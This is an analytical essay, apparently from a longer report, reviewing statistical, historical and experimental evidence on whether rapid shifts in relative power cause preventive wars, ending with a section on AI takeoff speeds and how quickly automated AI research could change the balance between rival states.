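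Bell and Johnson (2015) argue in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* that earlier tests used the wrong measure. A leader considering preventive war cares about a rival's future strength, but most data sets record only its past strength. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used the forecasts to estimate its chance of winning a future war. The higher that chance, the more likely another state was to start a war against the state.

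This test matches the theory most closely, because its outcome is a war started against the state that is gaining. In power transition theory, by contrast, the rising state usually attacks. Fogg's data suggest that neither pattern dominates. In his strongest cases of power transition, which paired states that were close to parity and mattered a lot to each other, the state seeking change started 49 percent of the conflicts under a broad definition and 53 percent under a narrow one. He relied on other researchers' judgments about who was seeking change, and in some of the wars they had coded neither side as seeking it.

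The main weakness of Bell and Johnson's test is that it uses a model's forecasts rather than those of any actual government. A leader in 1910 had no such model, and may have feared a rival that the model rates as harmless. Their result also concerns how strong a state is likely to become, so it supports the preventive motive but doesn't show whether a rise over three years is more likely to lead to war than the same rise over thirty.

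Schub's study of nuclear programmes also starts from shifts that governments could see coming. His poster adds 16 expected shifts in capability between major powers to the 113 nuclear cases. In this larger set, the declining state's initial lead predicted preventive conflict even after accounting for the duration of each shift. Because every case involves an expected shift, the study can show which shifts lead to conflict but not how much safer the pairs would have been without one. In Schub's model, it takes a larger shift to break down bargaining near parity than when one side is far ahead, and he draws a hopeful conclusion from this for the United States and China.

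### Half a million dyad-years

Fogg's test is by far the largest, with 513,818 dyad-years from 1821 to 2001 in its main regressions. For each pair of states, he calculated how much the gap between their CINC scores had changed per year over the previous five years. He rescaled the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means the largest change in the data. He counted any use of force as a war. There were 616 of these, and one began in about 0.11 percent of dyad-years.

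His main regressions compare each pair of states with itself in other years, so lasting features of a pair, such as a shared border, cannot explain the result. They also control for how close the pair was to parity, the two states' average power, whether they were allies, their forms of government and their diplomatic contacts. With these controls, the probability of conflict in a given year was about 6.4 percentage points higher at the fastest shift than at no shift. Going from parity to the widest power gap in the data lowered it by about 7.8 points.

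Six percentage points is a large increase over a base rate of 0.11 percent, but almost no pair comes near the fastest shift. The average shift was under 1 percent of the largest. A more realistic comparison is an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a variable varies. This is about 3 percent of the range and adds roughly 0.2 points, which would nearly triple a typical pair's annual risk, from 0.11 percent to about 0.31 percent, if the effect is real.

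Fogg also let the effect of speed vary with whether a pair of states was relevant, meaning that the two were near each other or at least one was a strong power. Fast shifts went with much more conflict within relevant pairs and no increase within other pairs. This is reassuring, since a change in relative power should matter little to states that rarely deal with each other.

There are several reasons for caution, though. A use of force can be a border clash in which nobody dies, and these data count it the same as the Second World War. The five-year period runs up to the year of the conflict, so it includes any mobilisation for the conflict itself. Fogg recognised this problem but answered that the model would still be useful for prediction. That is reasonable for forecasting wars, but it does not help to establish whether slowing a shift would prevent one.

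Fogg's main measure doesn't distinguish a closing power gap from a widening one, so a dominant state pulling away from its rivals counts the same as a challenger catching up. In a regression that kept the direction and included no other variables, a widening gap predicted more conflict. Organski's theory is about a challenger catching up, which is different from claiming that conflict tends to accompany any large change in relative power.

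Fogg ran a second version of the test in which he divided the shift by the pair's average power. This proportional shift had a slight negative effect, about 0.35 points across its whole range, and was significant only at the loose 10 percent level. The measure kept the direction of the shift, with higher values meaning that the gap was widening. The negative effect therefore means that pairs whose gap was closing fought slightly more often, much as power transition theory would predict. It does not show that speed is unimportant when measured in proportion to the states' power. Fogg also defined a proportional measure that ignores direction, which would have been the natural counterpart to his main one, but he did not use it in his regressions.

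*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook on the causes of war, reports a smaller test of the same kind. It covers 1816 to 2010 and includes only politically relevant pairs of states, in which at least one is a major power or the two are close together. It measures speed as the proportional change in relative power from the current year to the next, and tests whether speed is related to the start of a militarised dispute, which may involve only a threat of force. The average yearly shift was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and half of all shifts were below 0.05. Larger shifts went with more disputes, and the result was statistically significant, but the chapter calls the practical difference negligible.

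Using next year's shift seems closer to the theory, because a declining state should attack before the shift happens. But if a dispute breaks out in March, both sides may spend the next year and a half arming, so the "future" shift may be a result of the dispute. The regression also controls only for how long the two states had been at peace, and large shifts may simply be more common in violent regions.

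### Do fast shifts make wars spread?

The tests above concern the outbreak of conflict. Shirkey (2020), in *Which Wars Spread?*, asked why outside states join some wars and stay out of others. He expected wars that grow out of commitment problems to draw in more states, because a declining state that fights to stop a rival's rise may need to cripple the rival or overthrow its government rather than just win a province. Such aims threaten neighbours and leave more spoils to share with allies.

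He measured the shift in relative power between the two main opponents over five years. If *r* is the rising state's CINC score divided by the declining state's, the measure is

$$1-\frac{r_{\text{before}}}{r_{\text{after}}}$$

If two states start with equal scores and end with 12 and 8 percent of world capabilities, their ratio goes from 1 to 1.5, which gives a shift of a third. Two minor states that go from equality to 0.12 and 0.08 percent get the same value. Shirkey ended the five-year period one year before the war so that last-minute mobilisation would not be counted as a power shift.

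Data existed for 79 of the 94 interstate wars between 1816 and 2008. Larger shifts before a war made outside intervention more likely. For a great power that bordered the war, a one-standard-deviation increase in the shift raised the probability of joining from 33 to 45 percent before 1945, and from 7 to 11 percent afterwards. For a small neutral neighbour of a war that involved a great power, the same increase also raised the chance of attack or occupation from about 2 percent to nearly 5.

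Shirkey's finding complements Kim and Morrow's argument that power transitions cause small wars, some of which become big ones for other reasons. If Shirkey is right, the power shift itself may be one of those reasons, so a fast shift could make a war much worse without making it much more likely. The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Each state that could have joined a war counts as a separate observation, but all the states facing the same two opponents share the same value for the shift, so the result in effect rests on 79 wars rather than thousands of decisions. The sample also includes only wars that had already started, so it can't be used to test whether fast shifts cause wars.

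Third parties can also keep a shift peaceful. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective deterrence in the shadow of shifting power*, studied coalitions that had won a war together. War between the winners was more likely when power shifted among them, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. While the old enemy remains strong, the partners need each other and can accept a change in their relative strength. After 1945, the Soviet threat may have given the United States and its Western European allies a reason to tolerate each other's gains.

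Johnson and Joiner argue in *Power changes, alliance credibility, and extended deterrence* that alliance members are more likely to break their promises to each other when they have gained or lost a lot of power since forming the alliance. Adversaries can see this and are more tempted to attack. A study that looks only at the attacker and its target would miss these shifts among allies.

### Why the results differ

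The tests disagree partly because their authors asked different questions:

| Test | Measure of the shift | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Morrow | Rising state's growth rate | War between great powers | No effect |
| Lemke | Presence of a preventive motive | War | No consistent effect |
| Bell and Johnson | Forecast of a state's future chance of winning | Another state starts a war against it | Risk rises |
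| Fogg | Absolute change in CINC gap over past five years | Use of force | Risk rises |
| *Commitment Problems* | Proportional change over next year | Militarised dispute | Risk rises by very little |
| Shirkey | Proportional change over five years, ending a year before the war | Outside state joins an existing war | Risk rises |

The choice between absolute and proportional change makes a big difference. Suppose a great power goes from 20 to 22 percent of world capabilities, while a minor state goes from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The great power's absolute gain is twenty times as large, but its share has grown by only a tenth while the minor state's has doubled. An absolute measure therefore gives high values mostly to pairs that include a great power, and great powers fight more than other states. Fogg adjusted for average power, but that adjustment alone is unlikely to remove the whole problem.

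For the same reason, his half a million observations contain much less information than half a million independent ones would. The United States' share of world capabilities rose steeply in the early 1940s, which changed the gap between it and nearly every other country at once, from Germany to Honduras. This one event appears in the data as dozens of fast shifts, in years when the United States was also fighting a world war. A significance test that treats those pairs of countries as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty.

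Proportional change is closer to the bargaining models, since the odds of winning a war depend on the two sides' relative strength. But it gives small states volatile scores. A poor country can double its military spending in a year by buying a few squadrons of aircraft, with little consequence.

Measures of power also miss some of the shifts that frighten governments most. CINC does not include railways, for example, so it misses the trans-Siberian line that alarmed Japan in 1904. Fogg's list of strong power transition wars leaves out the Russo-Japanese War, partly because his data include all of Russia's power when only the forces that could reach the Pacific mattered. *Power, Parity, and Place* argues more generally that researchers misjudge relative power when they forget that a state's strength declines with distance. CINC also has no component for nuclear weapons, so a new one hardly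 registers. The data therefore often miss the sudden jumps that theorists consider most dangerous, and the tests mostly measure industrial growth and changes in the size of armies.

Past shifts are also only a rough guide to expected ones. A country recovering from civil war and one beginning to industrialise may both have gained 20 percent on a neighbour in the last five years. The neighbour can expect the recovery to end and the industrialisation to continue, so only the industrialising country gives it much reason to consider a preventive war. Shirkey wrote that he would have preferred to measure expected shifts but did not have the data. A rough stand-in usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. If past and expected shifts have a correlation of 0.5, a simple test with past shifts will find only about half of the true effect. This could be one reason why Lemke found no consistent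 effect but Bell and Johnson did find an effect.

Arming for a war that a state already expects biases the estimates the other way, making speed look more dangerous than it is. Shirkey ends the measurement a year before the war, which removes the final mobilisation but not a longer arms race. Germany passed a large expansion of its army in 1913 and Russia was planning one too, so a measure that ends in 1913 already includes some of the preparation for 1914.

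Some of the most dangerous shifts never happen, so they never enter the data. Debs and Monteiro made this point about weapons programmes, which a state may not start if it expects an attack. Benson and Smith (2021) extend it to alliances. A new alliance can change the balance of power almost overnight, yet alliances rarely provoke preventive wars. Benson and Smith argue that prospective allies see the danger and avoid it by offering concessions to the state that the alliance would threaten, or by limiting how much power the alliance adds and how quickly it takes effect. If so, the alliances that researchers observe are fairly safe because their members designed them to be.

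An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 governments each consider a sudden increase in their power. For 80 of them, the increase would carry a 50 percent risk of war, so they decide against it. The other 20 face a risk of only 10 percent and go ahead. A study of the shifts that took place would find a 10 percent risk of war, although the average risk across all 100 was 42 percent. The real proportions are unknown, and governments probably judge the danger much less accurately, but some selection of this kind must occur.

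This selection matters less for shifts that no one chose, such as industrialization, because a government can't stop them as easily as it can cancel a weapons programme. Tests based on economic growth should therefore be less affected by missing cases than tests based on armies or alliances. This makes Kim and Morrow's null result somewhat more informative, although growth usually seems too slow to cause a war under Powell's condition.

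There are very few great-power cases, which matter most for the theory. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, which explains how a Harvard project chose its cases of rising and ruling powers, counts only six of the 95 interstate wars since 1816 as meeting the project's criteria. Fogg and others enlarge the sample by adding hundreds of smaller states. The extra cases help only if Burundi and Rwanda respond to a power shift in the same way as Britain and Germany, which is possible but cannot be tested with these regressions.

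### From yearly risk to total risk

The dyad-year tests estimate only yearly risk. Even Fogg's results do not support the claim that fast transitions carry more total risk. Once he included the other variables, each extra unit of speed added about the same amount to the yearly risk.

Suppose a pair of states near parity would face a 1 percent yearly risk of war if their relative power were not changing, and that a 20-year transition adds 1 percentage point. The yearly risk is then 2 percent, and the total risk over the transition is about 33 percent. A transition three times as fast adds 3 points, for a yearly risk of 4 percent, but it lasts less than 7 years, so its total risk is about 24 percent. Faster transitions have a lower total risk whenever the added risk is proportional to speed and there is some existing risk. Tripling the speed triples the added risk per year but cuts the number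 of years to a third, so the total added risk stays about the same, while the ordinary risk of being near parity has less time to accumulate.

Fogg's raw data hint at a steeper increase, since conflict was rare at most speeds and rose sharply among the fastest fifth of cases. That rise mostly disappeared when he compared each pair of states with itself over time and controlled for the other variables, so it may largely reflect which states have fast shifts rather than the effect of those shifts.

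To measure total risk directly, a researcher would have to treat each transition as one case, record how long it took, and check whether the two states went to war during it or within a fixed period afterwards. Kugler and Organski come closest to this design with their twenty cases, but they did not record speed.

### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that states attack rivals they expect to become stronger. Bell and Johnson measured something close to what leaders care about and looked at who started the war. Lemke's null result counts against this finding, though less than it would if he had measured expectations in the same way. The finding supports the preventive motive in general. None of these studies tests Levy's 1987 hypothesis that the motive grows with the expected rate of decline as well as with its final extent, because none varies the rate while keeping the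 extent fixed.

The large positive effect that Fogg found is much less secure. It could arise because great powers are prominent in an absolute measure, because states arm before a war, or because some dominant states were pulling further ahead. Some of it may be a real effect of speed, but we can't tell how much from his regressions. The textbook test used a proportional measure and a narrower set of pairs, and found almost no effect of practical importance, even though the effect of disputes on the next year's armies should have pushed the estimate up.

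Shirkey's result has few competing findings because few others have studied the spread of wars this way. It deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about power transitions. He removed the last year of preparation from his measure, and the sharp rise in attacks on neutral states fits his explanation that these wars have larger aims. If the result holds, the speed of a power shift may be more closely related to how many other states a war draws in than to how often states go to war.

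## What do great-power cases and laboratory games add?

Regressions on dyad-years depend on an index of power and show little about what a particular government feared. Studies of individual great powers can show more, but only a few dozen cases are usable. In a laboratory, researchers can set the exact size of a power shift, but their players are students.

### A declining state's war plan

Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, compared twelve power shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. A pair qualified if one state's output changed by at least 20 percent relative to the other's over about a decade and the declining state's planners saw the rising one as their main enemy in the region. War broke out in ten cases. The exceptions were Britain's decline relative to the United States before 1914 and Russia's relative to Germany between 1870 and 1890.

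Lee argues that the outcome depends mostly on the declining state's military strategy. An army using a manoeuvre strategy strikes at weak points and cuts the enemy's command and supply lines, as Germany did in France in 1940, while one using an attrition strategy wears the enemy down in frontal battles. A state with a manoeuvre plan expects a quick victory with few losses. It also has to keep the plan secret, so the rising state underestimates the danger and offers too little to prevent a war.

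All five declining states with manoeuvre plans attacked. Of the seven with attrition plans, two stayed at peace, one attacked, and four were attacked by the rising state. Lee gave a theory credit for a case only if it predicted both whether war would break out and who would start it. On this test, his own theory explained seven cases and power transition theory explained two. A theory based on the declining state's military superiority explained four, and one based on the ease of attack explained three.

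Seven correct out of twelve is only one better than the simple rule that the declining state always attacks, which would have got six right. Eight of the ten wars were part of the two world wars, so they are not independent cases. A government that already wants to attack also has good reason to look for a plan that promises a quick victory. Lee replies that Austria-Hungary attacked in 1914 without such a plan, but this explanation could still apply to the other five cases.

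Lee used the pace of the shift only to choose cases and never tested its effect. The lengths of his periods also cannot show that fast shifts cause wars, because he ended a period when war broke out, which made it shorter. The five shortest periods, of 8 to 16 years, all ended in war, while the peaceful ones lasted 20 and 54 years.

His argument suggests how a slow economic shift could become a sudden military one. A manoeuvre plan works only while the enemy has gaps in its defences. As the rising state gets richer it can fill them, and eventually the declining state has to fall back on attrition. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning is 0.7 while the plan works and 0.4 afterwards. The economic balance may shift by only 1 percent a year, but in the year the last gap closes the chance of winning falls by 0.3. That exceeds Powell's threshold, which is 0.25 when states are patient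 and a fifth of the benefits is at risk.

According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), Germany's plan in 1914 for a war on two fronts assumed that Russia would need six weeks to mobilise, but railways built with French money were cutting that time to two weeks. This case may weaken the objection that economic growth shifts power too slowly to trigger a preventive war, at least for states whose plans depend on a narrow advantage.

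### Falling fast and pulling back

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, studied how great powers respond to decline. They counted a power as in acute relative decline if it dropped at least one place in the ranking by share of world output and stayed there for five years or more. They found eighteen such cases since 1870. In eleven to fifteen of them, the state retrenched, meaning it cut back its foreign commitments to match its reduced means. War broke out around the time of the change in rank in only one to four cases.

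Unlike Lee, they did examine speed, and found that the rate of decline was the best guide to how far a state would retrench and in what way. The faster it fell, the more likely it was to drop risky commitments, lean on allies, cut military spending and stay out of disputes. The authors' policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, gives some comparisons over five-year periods:

| Measure | Declining great powers | Comparison group |
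|---|---|---|
| Change in military personnel | −0.8 percent | +2.1 percent (other great powers) |
| Change in military spending | +2.2 percent | +8.4 percent (other great powers) |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (average great power) |

Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute.

This is the most direct historical evidence on speed, and it goes against the claim that fast shifts are more dangerous. The states with large declines also signed about twice as many alliance agreements within five years as the average great power, which counts against Levy's point that a fast-falling state has no time to find allies.

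The pattern may have less comforting explanations. A great power's output often collapses because it has just lost a war, and a defeated state cuts its army and avoids new quarrels whatever it thinks of its rivals. A drop in rank can also be trivial, as when a state with 9.0 percent of world output falls behind one with 9.1, and the state that overtakes it may be a friend. A critic writing in Defense One (2018) noted that Britain is the declining power in six of the sixteen cases in the authors' later book. As an island with a large empire, Britain could give up distant commitments without exposing its own territory, which Austria-Hungary could not do.

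The authors also report that six of fifteen retrenching states regained their former rank, while none of the states that refused to retrench did. But only three states refused. Even if each had the same 40 percent chance of recovery as the retrenching states, there would be about a 22 percent chance that none of them recovered.

Lee found war in ten of twelve cases, while MacDonald and Parent found it in at most four of eighteen, mainly because they chose cases and counted wars differently. Lee included only pairs in which the declining state already saw the other as its main enemy, and he counted a war at any point in the period. MacDonald and Parent included every fall in rank and counted only wars close to it. Decline by itself therefore seems fairly safe, but it seems much less safe when a state is losing ground to an established enemy. Retrenchment may not help against such an enemy,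 since the rising state attacked in four of Lee's cases.

### Sixteen rivalries and twelve wars

The best-known set of cases comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He named the "Thucydides Trap" after the Greek historian's remark that Athens's rise, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. The Belfer Center, which hosts his project, lists sixteen rivalries between a rising power and a ruling one since the late fifteenth century, including Britain and Germany before 1914, and counts twelve that ended in war.

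The figure of twelve out of sixteen cannot show that fast shifts are more dangerous than slow ones. In its explanation of the project's method, the Belfer Center defines the cause under study as a "rapid shift in the balance of power". If the researchers kept to this definition, they have no slow transitions for comparison. They also acknowledge that national power has no agreed measure, and they relied on the judgments of leading historians.

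DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XII-2*, discuss political scientist Steve Chan's book-length critique of Allison. Chan objects that Allison leaves too little room for leaders' choices and has no precise measure of power. He also lists many great-power wars that happened without a power transition. Those wars matter because judging how much risk a transition adds requires knowing how often great powers fight without one.

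Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* (2010) found that great powers were at peace for only about a twentieth of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. They were at war 71 percent of the time in the eighteenth century and 29 percent of the time between 1815 and 1914. At least four of Allison's twelve wars began in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when almost any pair of rivals would probably have fought within a few decades. His project also counts wars between the Ottoman and Habsburg empires from 1526 to 1699 as part of one rivalry, and it is hard to call a power shift rapid if its effects take 173 years to appear.

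Allison's project and Lee even disagree about which state was rising in three of the wars they both cover:

| War | Declining state in Lee's cases | Ruling power in Allison's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Japan, 1904–05 | Japan | Russia |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941–45 | Germany | Soviet Union |
| Japan and the United States, 1941–45 | Japan | United States |

Lee judged power shifts by relative economic output over a decade or more, while the historians Allison relied on gave more weight to conquest and military strength. Both codings are plausible, since Japan in the 1930s could be expanding across Asia while its economy fell further behind the American one. But researchers cannot rank these shifts by speed until they agree on which country was gaining power.

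The most sudden shift among Allison's cases ended peacefully. Portugal led Europe in overseas exploration until Columbus reached the Americas for Spain in 1492, and the Belfer Center writes that the balance between the two "changed almost overnight". Two years later they divided the new lands in the Treaty of Tordesillas. Both remembered a costly war in the 1470s, and both feared excommunication by the pope, who had proposed the first dividing line. The pope could therefore punish a broken promise to some extent, but the bargaining models include no such enforcer and few modern rivals have one.

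German rearmament in the 1930s was a fast shift that ended in war. Germany built 368 military aircraft in 1933 and 5,235 in 1938, and its army grew from 39 divisions in 1936 to 103 in 1939. The preventive argument implies that France and Britain should have attacked early, while they were still much stronger, but they waited, and Germany started the war once it had armed.

Lebow doubts that fear of rising powers causes many wars. He reviews wars since 1648 and concludes that rising and dominant powers seldom fight each other. Rising states want recognition as great powers, and they usually seek it by defeating weaker states or once-great powers in decline. The established powers then tend to accept them, as they accepted Germany after 1870 and Japan after 1905. His main exceptions are France's war with Prussia in 1870 and Russia's with Japan in 1904, in which the older power badly misjudged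 the newer one's strength.

Speed could have contributed to such misjudgments. Japan increased its army personnel ninefold in the decade after 1895, so a Russian estimate only a few years old would have been far too low. In that case, a fast rise would be dangerous because it leaves the established power overconfident, which is nearly the opposite of the preventive argument.

### Two overtakings in numbers

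The United States overtook Britain peacefully, while Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 after a decade of Soviet industrialisation. If speed explained the difference, the Soviet rise should have been much faster than the American one. The figures below are based on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| Pair | Rising state's yearly growth | Declining state's yearly growth | Rising state's output as a share of its rival's |
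|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, 1870–1913 | 3.9 percent | 1.9 percent | 98 percent, then 230 |
| Soviet Union and Germany, 1928–1938 | 5.7 percent | 2.7 percent | 88 percent, then 118 |

The Soviet Union gained on Germany by about 3 percentage points a year and the United States on Britain by 2, a modest difference. Nearly all of the Soviet gain came between 1928 and 1932, when the Depression cut German output by about 16 percent. Soviet output was about 115 percent of Germany's in 1932, shortly before Hitler took power, and 118 percent in 1938. The fast part of the economic shift therefore ended nine years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

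The Red Army grew from about 1.5 million men in 1938 to roughly 5 million by June 1941, when Germany invaded. A German planner could have seen this growth as a reason to attack before the Soviet Union became stronger. But in the mid-1920s, before Soviet industrialisation began, Hitler had already written about taking land in Russia. German commanders also thought the Red Army was weak and expected their manoeuvre plan to defeat it within months, which fits Lee's theory fairly well. Fear of rapid Soviet growth may have affected the timing of the attack, but it doesn't seem necessary to explain why Germany attacked.

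American military power also grew quickly, with naval tonnage nearly tripling between 1900 and 1910, or about 11 percent a year. British leaders did not always expect peace. In January 1896, during a dispute over Venezuela's border, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that a war with America in the near future was more than a possibility. Salisbury also regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power to "manageable proportions".

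By his account, then, the chance for a preventive war had passed by 1865. In 1904 the head of the Royal Navy thought that Britain could not escape an "overwhelming and humiliating defeat" if it fought the United States. A state that already expects to lose has little to gain by fighting early, since its chance of winning can hardly fall further. Britain instead gave way on Canada's border with Alaska, on fishing rights and on control of the future Panama Canal, and got no concessions in return. In the bargaining models the rising state makes concessions to the declining one to keep the peace, but here Britain, the declining state, made them.

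The two pairs differed in many other ways. An ocean lay between Britain and the United States, while Germany was building a fleet much closer to Britain. Britain could find no ally in the Americas against Washington. Germany and the Soviet Union shared a border after they divided Poland in 1939, and Hitler wanted to conquer the Soviet Union. These differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of speed from the two cases, and the economic shifts happened at similar speeds anyway.

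### Power shifts between students

In the laboratory, experimenters can hold everything else constant. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 students in Nanjing play a game in pairs, with different versions for different groups. In each of two stages, the rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens and ends the game. The winner takes 20 tokens, the total for both stages, and the loser gets nothing. If the declining player accepts the first offer, that player's chance of winning a fight then falls.

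In the main version, the declining player's chance of winning a fight falls from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second. Fighting at once is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so theory predicts that every declining player will attack. In another version, the chance falls from 70 to 30 percent. Fighting at once is worth only 9 tokens, so the rising player can offer enough to make attacking not worthwhile, and theory predicts that nobody will attack.

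The students played 20 rounds. The table shows how often the declining player attacked in the first stage:

| Version of the game | Prediction | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance falls from 80 to 30 percent | Always attack | 57 percent |
| Chance falls from 70 to 30 percent | Never attack | 41 percent |
| 80 to 30, rising player can bind itself to a second offer | Never attack | 44 percent |
| 80 to 30, players can chat for two minutes first | Always attack | 29 percent |
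| 80 to 30, same opponent in all rounds | Always attack | 37 percent |
| 80 to 30, fighting costs 9 tokens instead of 5 | Never attack | 27 percent |
| 80 to 30, fighting costs 1 token instead of 5 | Always attack | 72 percent |

Changing the odds, the cost of fighting or the ability to make binding promises shifted behaviour in the direction theory predicts, but by much less than the predicted jump from never to always. The first two versions differed by 16 percentage points, compared with a predicted 100.

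Abbink and colleagues conclude that a larger power shift causes more preventive wars. That reading is questionable, because the two versions of their game also differ in how strong the declining player is at the start. The starting chance of winning alone determines whether attacking is better than a good peace offer. A player who starts at 80 percent should attack even if the chance is about to fall only to 75, because attacking is worth 11 tokens and peace at most 10. A player who starts at 70 percent should accept a good offer even if the chance is about to fall to zero. The result therefore supports the general logic of the commitment problem, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a shift's size and no evidence about the effect of its duration.

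Letting players chat for two minutes roughly halved the attack rate, even though their promises were not binding and, in theory, talk should not help with a pure commitment problem. If governments behave at all like these students, a slow power shift could help by leaving time for diplomacy, even when promises cannot be enforced.

The other experiment, in Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), varied how much the future counts. Pairs drawn from 72 students repeatedly divided a resource, and after each round a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. Rejecting an offer triggered a lottery for permanent control of the resource. The rising player's chance of winning it was 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent in every later one. The chance of another round was 70 percent for half of the students and 30 percent for the other half. By Fearon's condition, the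 declining player should attack in the first group and accept an adequate offer in the second.

After some practice, declining players attacked in 63 percent of the first group's games and 51 percent of the second's, a difference that chance could fairly easily produce. The difference was clearer when the rising player offered at least 70 percent of the resource: the first group attacked in 61 percent of cases and the second in 35 percent. Tingley found almost no difference in the first half of the session, so the players seem to have needed time to see the danger of waiting.

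The power shift was the same size in both groups, but the experiment bears indirectly on speed. If a 0.7 chance of continuing corresponds to a one-year gap between rounds, a 0.3 chance corresponds to a gap of about three and a half years, because 0.7 to the power of 3.4 is about 0.3. The group with the 0.3 chance can loosely represent states that expect the same shift to arrive later, and its members attacked less. The comparison is rough, since real states would have more opportunities to negotiate in those extra years.

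### What students can and cannot show

These experiments can show that a coming loss of power makes people more likely to attack, even when nobody hates the other side or misreads its strength. Historical data cannot show this cleanly, because states whose power is shifting differ from other states in many ways. The students also played without any talk of war. The Nanjing instructions called them "Person A" and "Person B" and had them accept or reject offers, so patriotism and fear of killing played no part in their choices.

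The attack rates should not be applied to states. When theory predicted no attacks, two in five students still attacked, perhaps out of curiosity or resentment of a stingy offer. Such mistakes cost them little. Five tokens were worth one yuan, so the difference between 10 tokens for certain and an average of 11 from fighting was about three American cents. A cautious player could reasonably take the 10, which may explain part of the shortfall in attacks in the main version.

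When fighting cost 9 tokens, attacks became rare in the later rounds, once the players had learned how much they were losing. Governments facing a ruinous war might be even more careful, but they can't learn through practice rounds. They also have to guess the odds, which the students could read on a screen, and they decide in committees, under pressure from voters, generals and allies. Tingley sees no clear reason why experienced leaders would respond to the future in the opposite way from students, and suspects that they might learn the logic faster. This is a plausible argument about the direction of an effect, but it gives little basis for estimating its size.

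Neither study ran the obvious test, which is to compare the same total fall in power at different speeds. For example, with a fifth of the benefits at risk and a 0.9 chance of another round, the bargaining models predict war if power falls from 80 to 30 percent in one round, but allow a deal if the fall takes five. An experimenter could randomly assign players to the two versions and count attacks over the whole game, which would measure total risk as well as yearly risk.

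## How quickly could AI change the balance between rivals?

Economic growth usually shifts the odds of winning a war slowly, while a new weapon can shift them fast. AI could affect the odds in both ways, because the same systems can speed up an economy and help design weapons. How quickly the balance would change depends partly on how fast AI advances and partly on how long firms and governments need to apply the results.

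### What counts as a fast takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The best-known categories of takeoff speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff in his scheme takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

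Bostrom reasoned with a simple equation:

$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Nick Bostrom argued that the speed of an AI takeoff depends on optimization power, which is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance, which is how hard the AI is to improve. He expected the effort to grow sharply after a point he called crossover, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, so he judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

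The notes question whether crossover would come soon after human-level AI, using Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their time searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time, and the feedback is negligible. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, making those products 10 percent faster would make the company almost 10 percent more productive.

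AI developers have moved part of the way from the first case to the second. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The second figure is probably the better guide to how close crossover is, because writing code is only part of research and development.

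In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different definition, quoted by AI Impacts, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3 percent growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would require faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

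Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, while Christiano classifies them by whether weaker AI transforms the economy first. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in two years, and output grew at 3 percent a year until then but doubled within the following year, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate and Christiano would call it fast. Some writers now prefer "smooth" and "sharp" to avoid this confusion.

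Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that before anyone built an extremely capable AI, someone would probably build a slightly worse one with nearly as much effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, accepted that there would be a slightly worse AI but doubted that it would have nearly the same effect. He pointed out that the nuclear pile that first sustained a chain reaction also had precursors that almost did, but they produced little power. A technology can improve smoothly while its effects jump at a threshold, much as a war plan in Lee's account fails all at once when the enemy closes the last gap in the enemy's defences.

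Later researchers have tried to measure takeoff by what AI can do. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same approach, distinguishes how fast capabilities improve from how fast their impact on the world grows. The speed of impact matters more for rival states, and impact may grow much more slowly than capabilities improve.

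### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Chan and colleagues estimate how quickly AI progress could accelerate once AI does all the research on improving AI. Their estimate depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs, and gradually slows if *r* is below 1. In the simplest version of their model, each doubling of efficiency takes about a fifth less time than the one before if *r* is 1.5, and about a fifth more if *r* is 0.8.

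Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else ran short, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at the 2026 pace would then take about five weeks.

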